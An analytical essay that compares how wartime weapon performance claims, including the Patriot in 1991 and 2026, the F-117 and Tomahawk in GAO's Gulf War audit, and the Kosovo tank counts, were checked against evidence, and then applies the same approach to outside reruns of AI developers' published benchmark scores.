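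They began with the first frame that showed the Patriot's fireball. Air resistance stopped the hot gas almost at once, so they could use the fireball as a fixed point to correct for camera movement. They measured how far the Scud moved on screen from one frame to the next, then used this distance, the "jump", to measure the gap between the Scud and the centre of the fireball.

The Patriot could have exploded at any moment since the previous frame, and the Scud moved up to one jump in that time. A gap of *N* jumps on the screen therefore meant a gap of at least *N* − 1 when the Patriot exploded. The real gap could have been larger, because a flat picture can make two objects look closer together than they are, but not farther apart. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss if the gap was at least three jumps, and the average was about ten.

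On 26 January 1991, for example, the first of two Patriots fired at a Scud over Riyadh exploded about nine jumps away from it. If the Patriot exploded near the Scud's path, as the footage suggests, it missed by roughly 9 × 70 = 630 metres. Lewis and Postol thought the Patriot had probably destroyed itself after failing to detect the Scud.

When the fireball covered the Scud, the researchers did not estimate a distance. They followed the leading bright object towards the ground, looked for changes in its path or appearance, and treated a flash on impact as the explosion of a live warhead. In 12 other engagements, the footage did not show the Scud and the fireball together, so the researchers relied mainly on flashes and reports of damage.

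By the time the physicists' panel reviewed the work, Lewis and Postol had scored 29 engagements, up to two of which may have been duplicates. They found 28 failures, one case that may have been outside the area Patriot could defend, and no destroyed warheads. In four cases a Patriot seemed to hit the Scud without stopping the warhead. The Army had counted only 18 failures in the whole war, so the two results cannot both be right, even if Patriot succeeded in every unfilmed engagement.

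### Objections to the video analysis

The Army commissioned a study from its White Sands Missile Range, which concluded that commercial video could reveal nothing useful about Patriot's performance. GAO also cast doubt on the footage's reliability in a report, but it quoted White Sands and various individuals and did not analyse the tapes. White Sands had relied almost entirely on edited news broadcasts, while Lewis and Postol had obtained uncut tapes where they could.

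Zimmerman argued at the hearing that a successful Patriot's fireball would usually appear behind the Scud, because the Scud would have flown past it before the next frame. He was right, but the three-jump rule already allowed for this. He later made his own measurements, assuming the fireballs were 8.8 metres wide, but withdrew them in 1993 after accepting that the fireballs on the tapes looked far larger. They appeared to be 50 to 400 metres across, and nobody has fully explained why.

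Stein and colleagues had a better objection. They argued that Lewis and Postol's standards for success were almost impossible to meet, and sorted the 29 engagements by the most persuasive evidence for failure in each:

| Main evidence that Patriot failed | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Every filmed interceptor clearly missed | 4 |
| A bright object left the fireball on much the same path | 3 |
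| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other reasons | 2 |

They accepted only the eight cases with extensive damage as certain failures. A few pellets could disable a warhead without changing its path, so the bright object would keep falling and might produce a flash from the high-speed impact alone. Because the method would count such a success as a failure, it cannot measure a success rate, and 0 out of 29 is not good evidence that Patriot never worked.

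The argument depends heavily on the flashes. If they came from exploding warheads, at least 19 of the filmed engagements were failures, one more than the Army counted in the whole war. Without the engagements classed as failures because of flashes, only the eight with extensive damage remain, and eight failures are compatible with the Army's count.

Impact alone could plausibly explain the flashes from intact Scuds, but it is a much weaker explanation for those from Scuds that had broken up. The physicists' panel estimated that an intact Scud would hit the ground with 2,700 million joules of energy, compared with 1,100 million from the explosive in its warhead. A detached warhead would hit with only 74 million. One Scud that the cameras followed to the ground, or nearly so, did not explode and produced no visible flash. This also favours Lewis and Postol, though it is only one case.

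Stein and colleagues also challenged the clear misses. In their example, a successful Patriot crosses the Scud's path at an angle of 30 degrees while the camera points almost along the Scud's path. The Patriot passes within 10 metres of the Scud, but the gap on the screen is 3.8 jumps. The example shows that the three-jump rule can fail, but it does not explain the typical clear miss, because each jump in it covers only about 4 metres on the screen. A gap of ten jumps would therefore be about 40 metres, but Stein and colleagues say a Patriot with a 10-metre miss distance explodes no more than about 20 metres from its target.

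They describe two engagements in which the video showed only clear misses but searchers had recovered physical evidence of a hit. One Scud had holes from Patriot fragments, and parts of a Patriot were embedded in the debris of another. If the Army matched the debris to the right engagements, the video analysis was wrong about those two Scuds. Such evidence shows that a Patriot hit the missile, but not necessarily that it stopped the warhead from exploding.

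The eight accepted failures leave at most 36 successes in 44 engagements, or 82%, which rules out the original 96%. The Army's 59% is also hard to believe. It would require at least 11 of the other 21 filmed engagements to have been successes despite appearances, even if Patriot never failed off camera. If Patriot failed off camera at the Army's overall rate, about 17 of the 21 would have to be successes.

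### What the physicists concluded and what nobody can recover

The American Physical Society, the professional body for US physicists, appointed a panel in 1993 to examine the dispute. Sullivan and colleagues published the panel's findings in 1999. The panel reviewed Lewis and Postol's method but did not measure the tapes itself. It found most criticisms of the method unconvincing and thought it extremely unlikely that another analysis would overturn the finding that Patriot had performed very poorly. One member, O'Dean Judd, supported the overall conclusions but doubted some of the arguments for identifying the bright object as the warhead.

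The panel proposed combining the tapes with the Army's classified records. The Army could have released its score for each Scud, which would have shown exactly where the two sides disagreed. In March 1994 the Physical Society offered to do a joint study, but the Defense Department declined that May, saying another review would not add significantly to what it knew.

Opening the files could still settle some disagreements, but analysts cannot reconstruct the path of every Scud and Patriot, because nobody made continuous radar recordings, and they cannot examine craters that have been filled in. If we accept the four kills with the best evidence and the eight failures with extensive damage, Patriot's success rate was between 9% and 82%. The video makes the lower part of this range much more likely.

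Sullivan and colleagues recommended that a weapon's manufacturer and the office responsible for the weapon never be the only ones to judge how it performed. They also proposed treating a weapon's first use in war as a continuation of its testing, and sending technical staff into combat with new weapons to collect data, since the crews would be too busy. Stein and colleagues disputed many of the panel's findings but agreed almost completely with these recommendations.

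### The claims repeated in 2003 and 2026

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used upgraded Patriots and claimed a perfect interception record. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, challenged this claim with the Army's own report, which listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. That is a rate of 39%, which understates Patriot's performance because at least one of the other missiles blew up shortly after launch. A perfect record is possible if one counts only the missiles that Patriot tried to stop. Neither GAO nor CRS investigated the claim.

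The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. The Pentagon used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors at over $4 million each, according to a New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*. The Army said that Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, had proved their worth in combat. POGO's *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice* notes that the manufacturer, now called RTX, already described Patriot as "combat-proven" on its website.

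Early estimates of the defenders' success were high. Johnson's *‘Full-blown Crisis’* (2026) put the effectiveness of Patriot, THAAD and a ship-launched interceptor at nearly 100% as of 5 March, less than a week into the war. Later that month, JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) reported that American, Israeli and Arab defences had intercepted more than 90% of Iranian missiles and drones. JINSA is a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel.

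JINSA's figure does not show how well Patriot worked, because it combines many defences and counts drones along with much faster missiles. If a fifth of the incoming weapons were ballistic missiles and the defenders stopped 97% of everything else, they could reach 90% overall by stopping only 62% of the ballistic missiles. THAAD, Israel's Arrow or ships at sea would also have made some of those interceptions.

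The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, based its early assessment on reports from the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes the overall interception rate as apparently high. It notes that the United States had not independently verified the reports, but finds them consistent with Ukraine's results when Ukraine had enough interceptors. CSIS was an outside analyst, but it relied on figures from Gulf governments, which had the same incentive as the Army to report success. CSIS's later *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* calls the rates "high—though not perfect" and acknowledges extensive damage to bases.

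Postol, by contrast, told Wheeler that Patriot had succeeded in less than 5% of its attempts to intercept ballistic missiles. Oslobođenje describes his analysis as preliminary and says he used the same kinds of evidence as in 1991, but it does not list engagements or measurements that others could check. It also does not specify whether an attempt means one interceptor or one engagement. Counting each interceptor would lower the rate, as it did for the Sparrow in Vietnam.

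Wheeler's article appeared in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which advocates a more restrained American foreign policy. According to Ditz, in *MIT*, a news item on the campaigning website Antiwar.com, Postol had earlier put the success rate of Israel's Iron Dome at around 5% after the Gaza war of November 2012, while the Israeli military claimed 84%. Postol's work on the 1991 videos deserves attention because he and Lewis published their method and measurements. But that work doesn't make his estimate for 2026 credible, particularly since newer Patriots carry an interceptor that destroys a missile by colliding with it.

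Outsiders have published usable methods for assessing missile defences in earlier Iranian attacks. Fetter and Wright (2025) used press stories, published reports and video to estimate how many missiles Iran launched at Israel in 2024 and how many warheads got through. They found that Israel appeared to have stopped 80 to 85% of the missiles it engaged in April. Fetter had helped to write the sceptical study of Patriot and casualties in Israel, so he did not always accept official success rates. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* examined a later attack step by step. Of 200 missiles, 20 failed soon after launch, and video showed 165 of the remaining 180 approaching their targets. The author counted the missing 15 as interceptions but acknowledged that some might have failed on their own. These studies cover Israel's defences as a whole, so they do not give a rate for Patriot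 in 2026.

The damage in 2026 does not settle the dispute either. *The Failure of the Joint Force's Roles and Responsibilities in Missile Defense* (Ellison, 2026) reports that Iran targeted 20 American bases and facilities in eight countries between 28 February and 5 May, killing seven soldiers and wounding 380. Ellison leads a group that campaigns for missile defence, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures. But if Iran fired 3,000 missiles and drones, even a 90% interception rate would let 300 through.

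Hits also increase when defenders choose not to fire. The Jerusalem Post cites JINSA's finding that 3% of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas in the first two weeks, and about 27% from 13 to 22 March. Missiles that scattered many small bombs caused most of the increase, but Israel was also reportedly not trying to intercept some missiles, to save interceptors.

The success rate affects how many interceptors the United States should buy. If each interceptor has an independent probability *p* of stopping a missile, defenders need at least ln(0.1)/ln(1 − *p*) of them for a 90% chance of stopping it. That means one interceptor if *p* is 90%, four if it is 50%, and 45 if it is 5%. Forty-five interceptors would cost at least $180 million. In late 2026 the Senate was considering more than $12 billion for Patriot missiles.

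GAO found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" to replace the missiles it had used, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026). But a GAO director confirmed to Responsible Statecraft that the agency had not assessed how well Patriot and THAAD performed in combat and did not plan to. The evidence should be better than in 1991, because Stein and colleagues reported in 1999 that Patriot units had by then been equipped with built-in data recorders. If the recorders were running in 2026 and the Army gave investigators access, the investigators could compare the Army's claims with radar data from each engagement.

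## Audits and wreckage surveys after the Gulf War and Kosovo

After the Gulf War, GAO spent more than three years checking claims about the aircraft, bombs and cruise missiles that the United States had used. It compared manufacturers' advertisements and annual reports with the military's own records, which makes its evaluation the closest wartime parallel to a check on an AI developer's launch claims. After the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO checked more directly by sending a team to look for the vehicles its pilots had reported hitting. The team found 14 wrecked tanks, while the Pentagon had claimed about 120.

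### How GAO checked the claims

GAO did the audit between July 1992 and December 1995 for two members of Congress, and its full report was secret. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a short public summary, called many of the claims "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best available data, or unverifiable", but the auditors could publish little of their evidence. The Defense Department then declassified about 85% of the restricted material, which appeared in GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) more than six years after the war.

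By then the claims had influenced spending. A Pentagon review in 1993 cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the Gulf when it recommended which weapons to buy. By 1996 the services had bought or were buying more than $58 billion worth of guided weapons.

The auditors combined two databases. An Air Force research group had listed the attacks on 862 strategic targets and the aircraft and bombs used in them, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had assessed the damage to 357 of those targets during the war. GAO also interviewed more than 100 pilots, read the reports that units wrote after the fighting, and collected manufacturers' statements from annual reports, brochures and a trade magazine.

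These records were much better at showing what each aircraft had dropped than what each bomb had destroyed. DIA often assessed a target only after several types of aircraft had bombed it, so nobody could tell whose bombs had done the damage. Texas Instruments advertised that its guidance kits were on 5% of the ordnance but accounted for nearly half of the targets destroyed. GAO could neither confirm nor refute this claim because nobody had collected the necessary data.

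### The F-117's hit rate

The F-117 was a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs at night. The Defense Department told Congress that 1,634 of the F-117's 2,040 bombs had hit their targets, a rate of 80%. Lockheed, which made the aircraft, claimed "80 percent direct hits".

Analysts in the F-117s' own wing had watched the cockpit videos after each night's raids and recorded the hits and misses in a database. GAO went through the database and found problems with 535 of the 1,677 reported hits, or 32%. Some hits had more than one problem:

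- For 360, the database also gave a distance by which the bomb had missed its aiming point.
- For 96, there was no video.
- For 69, the video was faulty or did not show the impact.
- For 49, the analysts' own remarks contradicted the hit, for example by noting that the bomb was a dud.

The wing had relaxed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training it treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error and any bomb without video as a miss. During the war it counted a bomb as a hit if it had probably harmed the enemy, even if it struck the bunker next to the target. The Air Force's 1991 white paper publicly described a much stricter rule, under which pilots who hit the right building in the wrong place got no credit.

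The wing also credited some hits on the pilot's word alone, on the grounds that the F-117 had proved so accurate. This reasoning was circular, because those credits helped produce the accuracy figure. Air Force analysts trusted other pilots less. Without conclusive video, they credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three claimed, and F-111F pilots with one for every two.

Without the 535 doubtful hits, the hit rate falls from 80% to about 55%. GAO then changed the denominator from bombs dropped to strikes planned. The F-117s released no bombs on 569 of the 2,271 planned strikes, mostly because of bad weather, so they dropped bombs on only 75% of them. Multiplying by that 75% gives a hit rate per planned strike of 60% with the doubtful hits and 41% without them.

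The lower figure is too harsh. In half of the 360 cases with a recorded distance, the bomb landed within five metres of its aiming point, which is close enough to destroy many targets, although the worst was 164 metres away. If those 360 count as hits and the other doubtful cases do not, at least 70% of the bombs hit:

| Reported hits that count | Share of bombs dropped | Share of planned strikes |
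|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 60% |
| All except those with missing video, faulty video or contradictory remarks | At least 70% | At least 52% |
| Only those with no problem in the records | 55% | 41% |

The right-hand column is approximate, because some strikes used more than one bomb and so had more than one chance of a hit. Which column matters depends on the reader. An engineer judging the aiming system can reasonably ignore nights when cloud hid the target, but a commander has to count them when deciding how many aircraft to send.

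The official 80% was therefore probably too high, though perhaps by only ten percentage points. Lockheed's word "direct" was harder to defend because the wing had defined a hit so loosely.

Lockheed exaggerated more when it described the first night of the war. It claimed that 30 F-117s had struck 37 important targets and caused Iraq's air defence system to collapse. The wing's database recorded hits on only 21 of the 37, and the records for about half of that night's reported hits had problems. DIA assessed 11 of the air defence targets assigned to F-117s that night and found two damaged badly enough to need no further attack. Many other aircraft had also attacked the air defence system, and on the fifth day an intelligence summary described it as "down but not out".

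### Tomahawk and "one target, one bomb"

The Defense Department reported a "launching system success rate" of 98% for the Tomahawk cruise missile. This shows only that the launches worked, because it counts the 282 missiles that went on to cruising flight out of the 288 the Navy launched. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85% had hit their targets, but they assumed that Tomahawks had caused all the damage at their aiming points, even when other weapons had struck there too.

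The Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy's research centre, and DIA later studied 230 Tomahawks whose results they could judge. The hit rate was still secret in 1997, but GAO could publish that about as many missiles had failed to arrive as had hit. Others arrived but landed too far away, so the hit rate cannot have been much above 50%, and the estimate of 85% was too high by a factor of about 1.7 or more. Even the lower rate was generous, because the study counted any damage as a hit, including damage from fragments of a missile that had landed in the dirt nearby.

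Texas Instruments advertised its most advanced guidance kit for laser-guided bombs with the slogan "one target, one bomb". GAO selected 20 targets, each with a single aiming point, and found that aircraft had dropped at least two of these bombs on each target. The average was four and the maximum was ten.

These numbers show that commanders did not rely on one bomb, but not how many bombs each target needed. Planners sometimes ordered a second bomb as insurance, or another raid because they did not know that the first had worked. Aircraft hit one bunker with at least seven bombs, although their videos showed that the third and fourth had done enough damage. The Defense Department also objected that many of the 20 targets were hardened shelters, bunkers or bridges, which typically need more than one bomb even after a direct hit. GAO agreed, but the need for extra bombs on such targets is also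 a reason not to promise one bomb per target.

### What the manufacturers had said

Several claims were misleading because they left out a condition or described only part of the task:

| Manufacturer and product | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, F-16 aircraft | Works "no matter what the weather, day or night" | Cloud, haze, smoke and dust impaired guided weapons and sometimes made them unusable |
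| Martin Marietta, LANTIRN targeting system | Finds and attacks targets at night and in poor visibility | Had little or no ability to find targets through cloud, smoke or dust |
| McDonnell Douglas, Tomahawk missile | "Can be launched ... in any weather" | Weather was a greater problem near the target than at launch |
| Northrop, ALQ-135 radar jammer | "Proved itself by jamming enemy threat radars" | Still classified in 1997 |

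McDonnell Douglas's claim about the Tomahawk was close to literally true. The missile could be launched in a storm, but that is of little use if it can't find its target in one. The F-16 could also drop bombs in bad weather, but only unguided ones, which were less accurate.

Every manufacturer that GAO examined had made statements that the evidence did not fully support. Some admitted that they knew little about how their products had performed and had relied on hearsay. Because the auditors chose which statements to examine, their results do not show what share of all the manufacturers' claims was false. The auditors also found that the manufacturers were not appreciably less accurate than Defense Department officials about the same weapons. A buyer could therefore find that an advertisement agreed with an official report and still not know whether either was right.

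### The replies to GAO

The Defense Department did not dispute GAO's conclusions in 1996, and it accepted that the new F-117 figures corrected an exaggeration. It added that "two out of every five bombs delivered were on target", which it considered a great leap in accuracy. This understated the F-117's accuracy, because the 41% behind that statement was a share of planned strikes, including those on which no bomb was dropped. At least 55% of the bombs that F-117s dropped had hit.

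A much angrier response, *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by the Air Force Association, a group that supports the service. The article quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who objected that the auditors had averaged all the attacks between one damage assessment and the next, so an early raid by a stealth aircraft on a heavily defended target got no more credit than a later raid by an ordinary aircraft.

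This is a good objection to the way GAO compared aircraft. GAO gave part of the credit for a destroyed target to every type of aircraft that had bombed it, so an F-16 could get credit for damage done by an F-117. GAO used these results to argue that expensive aircraft had not proved generally more capable than cheap ones, but the data were too crude to show a difference even if there was one. Kaminski's objection does not affect the F-117's hit rate, which came from the wing's records of individual bombs.

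The magazine also argued that an average of 2.2 guided bombs per destroyed target was hardly a failure, when it had taken 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. The improvement was enormous, but destroying a target still took more than one guided bomb on average. The magazine's claim that air power had destroyed Iraq's command system by dawn on the first day was weaker, because GAO found that Saddam Hussein could still direct many of his forces at the end of the air campaign.

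The auditors had opinions too. One told The New York Times anonymously that people had lied to sell Congress the next generation of weapons. Winslow Wheeler, the study's assistant director, reported Postol's low estimate for Patriot in 2026. Readers don't have to trust either side on the F-117, because GAO published its categories and counts, and anyone can add the 360 disputed hits back in.

### Counting Iraqi tanks

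GAO's report also describes two attempts to count tanks destroyed from the air. In one, an Army intelligence centre examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind. The Iraqis had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, only 28 of them from aircraft. The investigators examined whatever tanks they could find, so the sample may not have been typical.

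The CIA compared aerial photographs of 12 Iraqi divisions. It counted a tank as lost to air attack if the tank had not moved from where it stood during the bombing to the area of the ground fighting. This method put losses to air attack at 1,135 of 2,665 tanks, or 43%. That figure was probably too high, because tanks that had broken down or been abandoned by their crews did not move either.

### The tank count in Kosovo

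NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. When the bombing ended, the Pentagon presented a slide with its estimate of Yugoslav losses. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, points out that the slide did not show whether NATO had destroyed the vehicles, damaged them or only attacked them. Defense Secretary William Cohen, however, spoke of "destroying" them.

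A Yugoslav general soon replied that he had lost only 13 tanks. He was no more reliable than the Pentagon, since he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, and NATO had lost two. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, ordered a review, which produced lower figures that September. In May 2000 Newsweek published much lower ones from a survey on the ground:

| Estimate | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
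|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav general, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Pentagon's figures were between 8.6 and 22.5 times as high as Newsweek's. The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* also reported Newsweek's finding that investigators had verified only 58 strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed" at the end of the war. That ratio of about 13 is hard to interpret because the 744 matches neither the Pentagon's estimate of 790 vehicles and guns nor NATO's later estimate of 635.

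### The Air Force's reply

Newsweek accused the Air Force of suppressing the survey. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) replied that Newsweek had obtained a working draft, dated 3 August 1999, of one part of a larger assessment. The Army, the Navy and GAO had access to it, which makes a cover-up unlikely.

The survey team's job was to examine the remaining equipment to see how well different bombs had worked. It arrived in early July, about four weeks after the last attacks and three months after some of the first. The Air Force argued that Yugoslav troops had by then removed everything they could repair or use for parts.

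The comparison between 120 tanks and 14 also mixed two categories. The Pentagon's figure included self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, and the survey found 12 of those in addition to the 14 tanks. The comparable survey figure is therefore 26, which reduces the overclaiming ratio for tanks from 8.6 to 4.6.

NATO's September count began with 1,955 missions on which pilots reported hits. The reviewers accepted a hit only if a second source supported the pilot, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture or an inspection on the ground. About half of the reports failed this test. The Independent gives the results for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

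| Result | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on the ground | 26 |
| Supported by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

The first two rows make up NATO's 93. They show that NATO probably hit 93 vehicles, but not that it destroyed all of them. A bomb that broke a tank's track would count as a successful strike, even if the crew repaired the track the next day. Much of the gap between 26 and 93 could therefore come from the difference between hitting a vehicle and destroying it.

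### Whether the Yugoslavs removed the wrecks

Rebecca Grant, a consultant who had worked on the Air Force's analysis of the war, defended the September count in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). She wrote that the Yugoslavs had used about 100 heavy transporters to haul away tanks, and that all 26 vehicles left behind were beyond repair.

Nardulli and colleagues doubted that the Yugoslavs had removed many wrecks. The army had few heavy transporters, they wrote, and no reason to risk air attack to collect useless vehicles. The survey team had visited almost every site in the pilots' reports and found no drag marks. It also found no destroyed equipment near Mount Pastrik, where B-52s had bombed Yugoslav troops late in the war and a pilot had reported many destroyed vehicles. The departing units seemed in good order and had plenty of undamaged equipment, although nobody counted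 it as it crossed the border.

The danger of air attack is a weak reason to think that Yugoslav forces left behind the vehicles damaged in the last few days of the war. According to the daily averages in Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 250 of NATO's 1,102 validated strikes on vehicles and guns took place in the first nine days of June. The bombing then stopped, and Yugoslav forces had until 20 June to leave, so they could have collected damaged vehicles without fear of attack. But they would have had little reason to take burned-out hulks, so the absence of hulks is still evidence against large numbers of destroyed tanks.

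Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement also suggest small losses. Between the start of 1999 and the start of 2000, its declared holdings fell by 9 tanks, 20 armoured carriers and 15 guns and mortars. Nardulli and colleagues warn that these declarations cannot replace a damage assessment. The survey found 14 destroyed tanks, compared with the declared fall of 9, so Yugoslavia must have understated its losses or replaced some of the tanks.

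Missing ground evidence had raised the Army's success rate for Patriot, but in Kosovo it lowered the number of vehicles counted as destroyed, because a count of wrecks leaves out any that were removed before the survey. If only half of the destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns were still there in July, the 26 wrecks would imply 52 destroyed. For the total to be 93, the Yugoslavs would have had to remove 72% of them. NATO might have estimated the share actually removed by checking how many of the wrecks in its wartime photographs were still there when the survey team arrived.

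The most plausible conclusion is that NATO destroyed at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, but far fewer than 120, and damaged a larger number than it destroyed. The evidence that many wrecks disappeared comes mainly from people with ties to the Air Force, which had an interest in showing that aircraft could defeat an army. An Air Force general, John Corley, led the September review, and his office also requested RAND's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*. The Army, which had the opposite interest, paid for *Disjointed War*. But Clark, the Army general who ordered the review, publicly defended its results.

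### A pilot returns to his targets

Phil Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft and later became an academic. In 2010 he visited six places he had attacked and compared his reports with what local people remembered. Haun (2019) writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that the witnesses supported his reports at the sites where he had seen his target clearly, but not at the one where he had inferred what it was.

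On 8 April 1999 he had fired a missile at what he took to be a self-propelled gun in a small convoy. Two brothers from the village told him that the missile had hit the gun and set off its ammunition, and that the gun had burned completely. They said that either the Yugoslavs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away other damaged vehicles. Their account supports the Air Force's explanation for the missing wreckage, at least at that site.

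On 12 May he had attacked a long metal barn. Intelligence had reported tanks in the area, and he could see earthworks of the kind that protect tanks, with muddy tracks leading to the barn. After he and two Turkish F-16s bombed it, the barn burned and gave off coloured smoke. For more than ten years he believed they had destroyed tanks. The family who lived there told him the tanks had left the day before. The bombs had killed 60 sheep and destroyed the family's car and tractor.

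The barn also shows a weakness in NATO's two-source rule. Haun was directing the F-16s that day, and NATO accepted such controllers' statements as confirmation of other pilots' reports. He and the F-16 pilots could have confirmed one another's mistake. Satellite pictures of the burned barn would not have shown what had been inside.

Six sites are too few to estimate an error rate, and Haun chose places near main roads to avoid unexploded bombs. The witnesses were also grateful to NATO, and he doubted the brothers' very high casualty figures. But gratitude doesn't explain why the family at the barn contradicted his report.

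Haun argues that the number of destroyed tanks was a poor measure of the air campaign in any case, because air attacks that frighten an army into hiding its tanks will destroy fewer of them. He does not claim that the campaign therefore succeeded. The Yugoslav forces hid their tanks and continued to force people from their villages, often travelling in cars taken from civilians.

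## AI developers' published scores run again by outsiders

Anyone with access to an AI model can check its published score by repeating the test, which was impossible for Patriot's success rate in the Gulf War. Outsiders who reproduced the developer's conditions have mostly got the same score, but those who used different software or a different version of the model have sometimes got less than half of it.

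### Eight developers on one science test

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question science test, with the results of its own runs. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
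| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that systematic overestimation is rare.

Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, however, so a single comparison could detect an exaggeration only if it was about four to six points or more. Averaging the gaps is more sensitive. The average excludes Mistral, which published no GPQA score for this model; Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven gaps average +1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 (the square root of the sum of the seven squared standard errors, divided by seven). The 95% interval runs from −0.9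 to +3.1, so the data fit both no inflation and an inflation of about three points.

That interval is probably too wide. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect luck in which questions the test contains. For DeepSeek R1, the usual formula for the standard error of a test score gives 3.2 points, which matches Epoch AI's figure. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so most of this luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The seven gaps also vary less than expected from errors of two or three points, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. An interval based on that spread runs from about 0.2 to 2.1 points. This suggests an inflation of about one point, which a developer could produce just by publishing the better of two runs, though seven models are too few to be sure.

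GPQA-Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to rerun, because the model needs no tools. Epoch AI warns that its result may not hold for other benchmarks.

### A wider comparison and a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) is broader in scope and found more inflation. Sam Donahue did the study as a fellow at SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. He collected 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's result and an independent result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6.

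Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The p-value is given as 0.29 on the project's home page and 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026). Neither is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not show that the two groups exaggerate equally.

The developers' scores came mainly from LLM Stats, a website that collects them. Most of the independent scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under standard conditions. These sources often use different names for the same model or benchmark, so Donahue had an AI model match them. If the AI's confidence in a match was below 0.85, it tried three more times, and Donahue's system accepted the match only if all three attempts agreed. When the records did not show whether two tests had used the same method, the AI judged that too. Mistakenly matching a model's reasoning version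 with its ordinary version could create a large gap between the two scores even if the developer had not exaggerated. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions.

The project also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the gap. SPAR's methodology page, *How We Built This*, uses the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, a model that scored 83.7% on GPQA-Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page calls this 0.2-point difference "typical of the overall mean", which cannot be right if the mean is 5.0 points. The 5.0 figure is probably the intended one, since it appears on two other pages of the site, one of which gives its interval.

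Even if the mean is right, it does not describe a typical score. If the pairs are independent, the interval implies that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a minority of very large gaps could account for much of the average. SPAR describes the distribution as skewed toward large gaps.

The two studies may not conflict. Epoch AI looked at one simple test, while Donahue had usable pairs for 15 benchmarks. MiMo-V2-Flash's small gap on that simple test fits Epoch AI's findings. On more complicated tests, a model can score many points higher with its developer's own harness than with the standard one.

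Independent scores can also be too low. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some of the companies returned empty or shortened answers, or refused requests because of rate limits. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should think. Outsiders who don't notice such faults will record failures that the model did not cause, and the developer's correct score will look inflated.

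### Gaps caused by the harness

OpenAI reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a different harness, lists it at 26%. The first score divided by the second gives an overclaiming ratio of 2.4, about the same as the worked example's ratio for a weapon that succeeded a tenth of the time.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) investigated the gap. In the leaderboard's logs, the model had called a file-editing tool 860 times, although the harness did not provide it. OpenAI had trained the model with that tool, but its paper did not disclose the full set of tools or the harness behind the published scores. Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b tasks without defining any tools, recorded which tools it tried to use, and built a harness that supplied them and used the model's own message format.

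| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) with tools | 90.4% | 91.7% |

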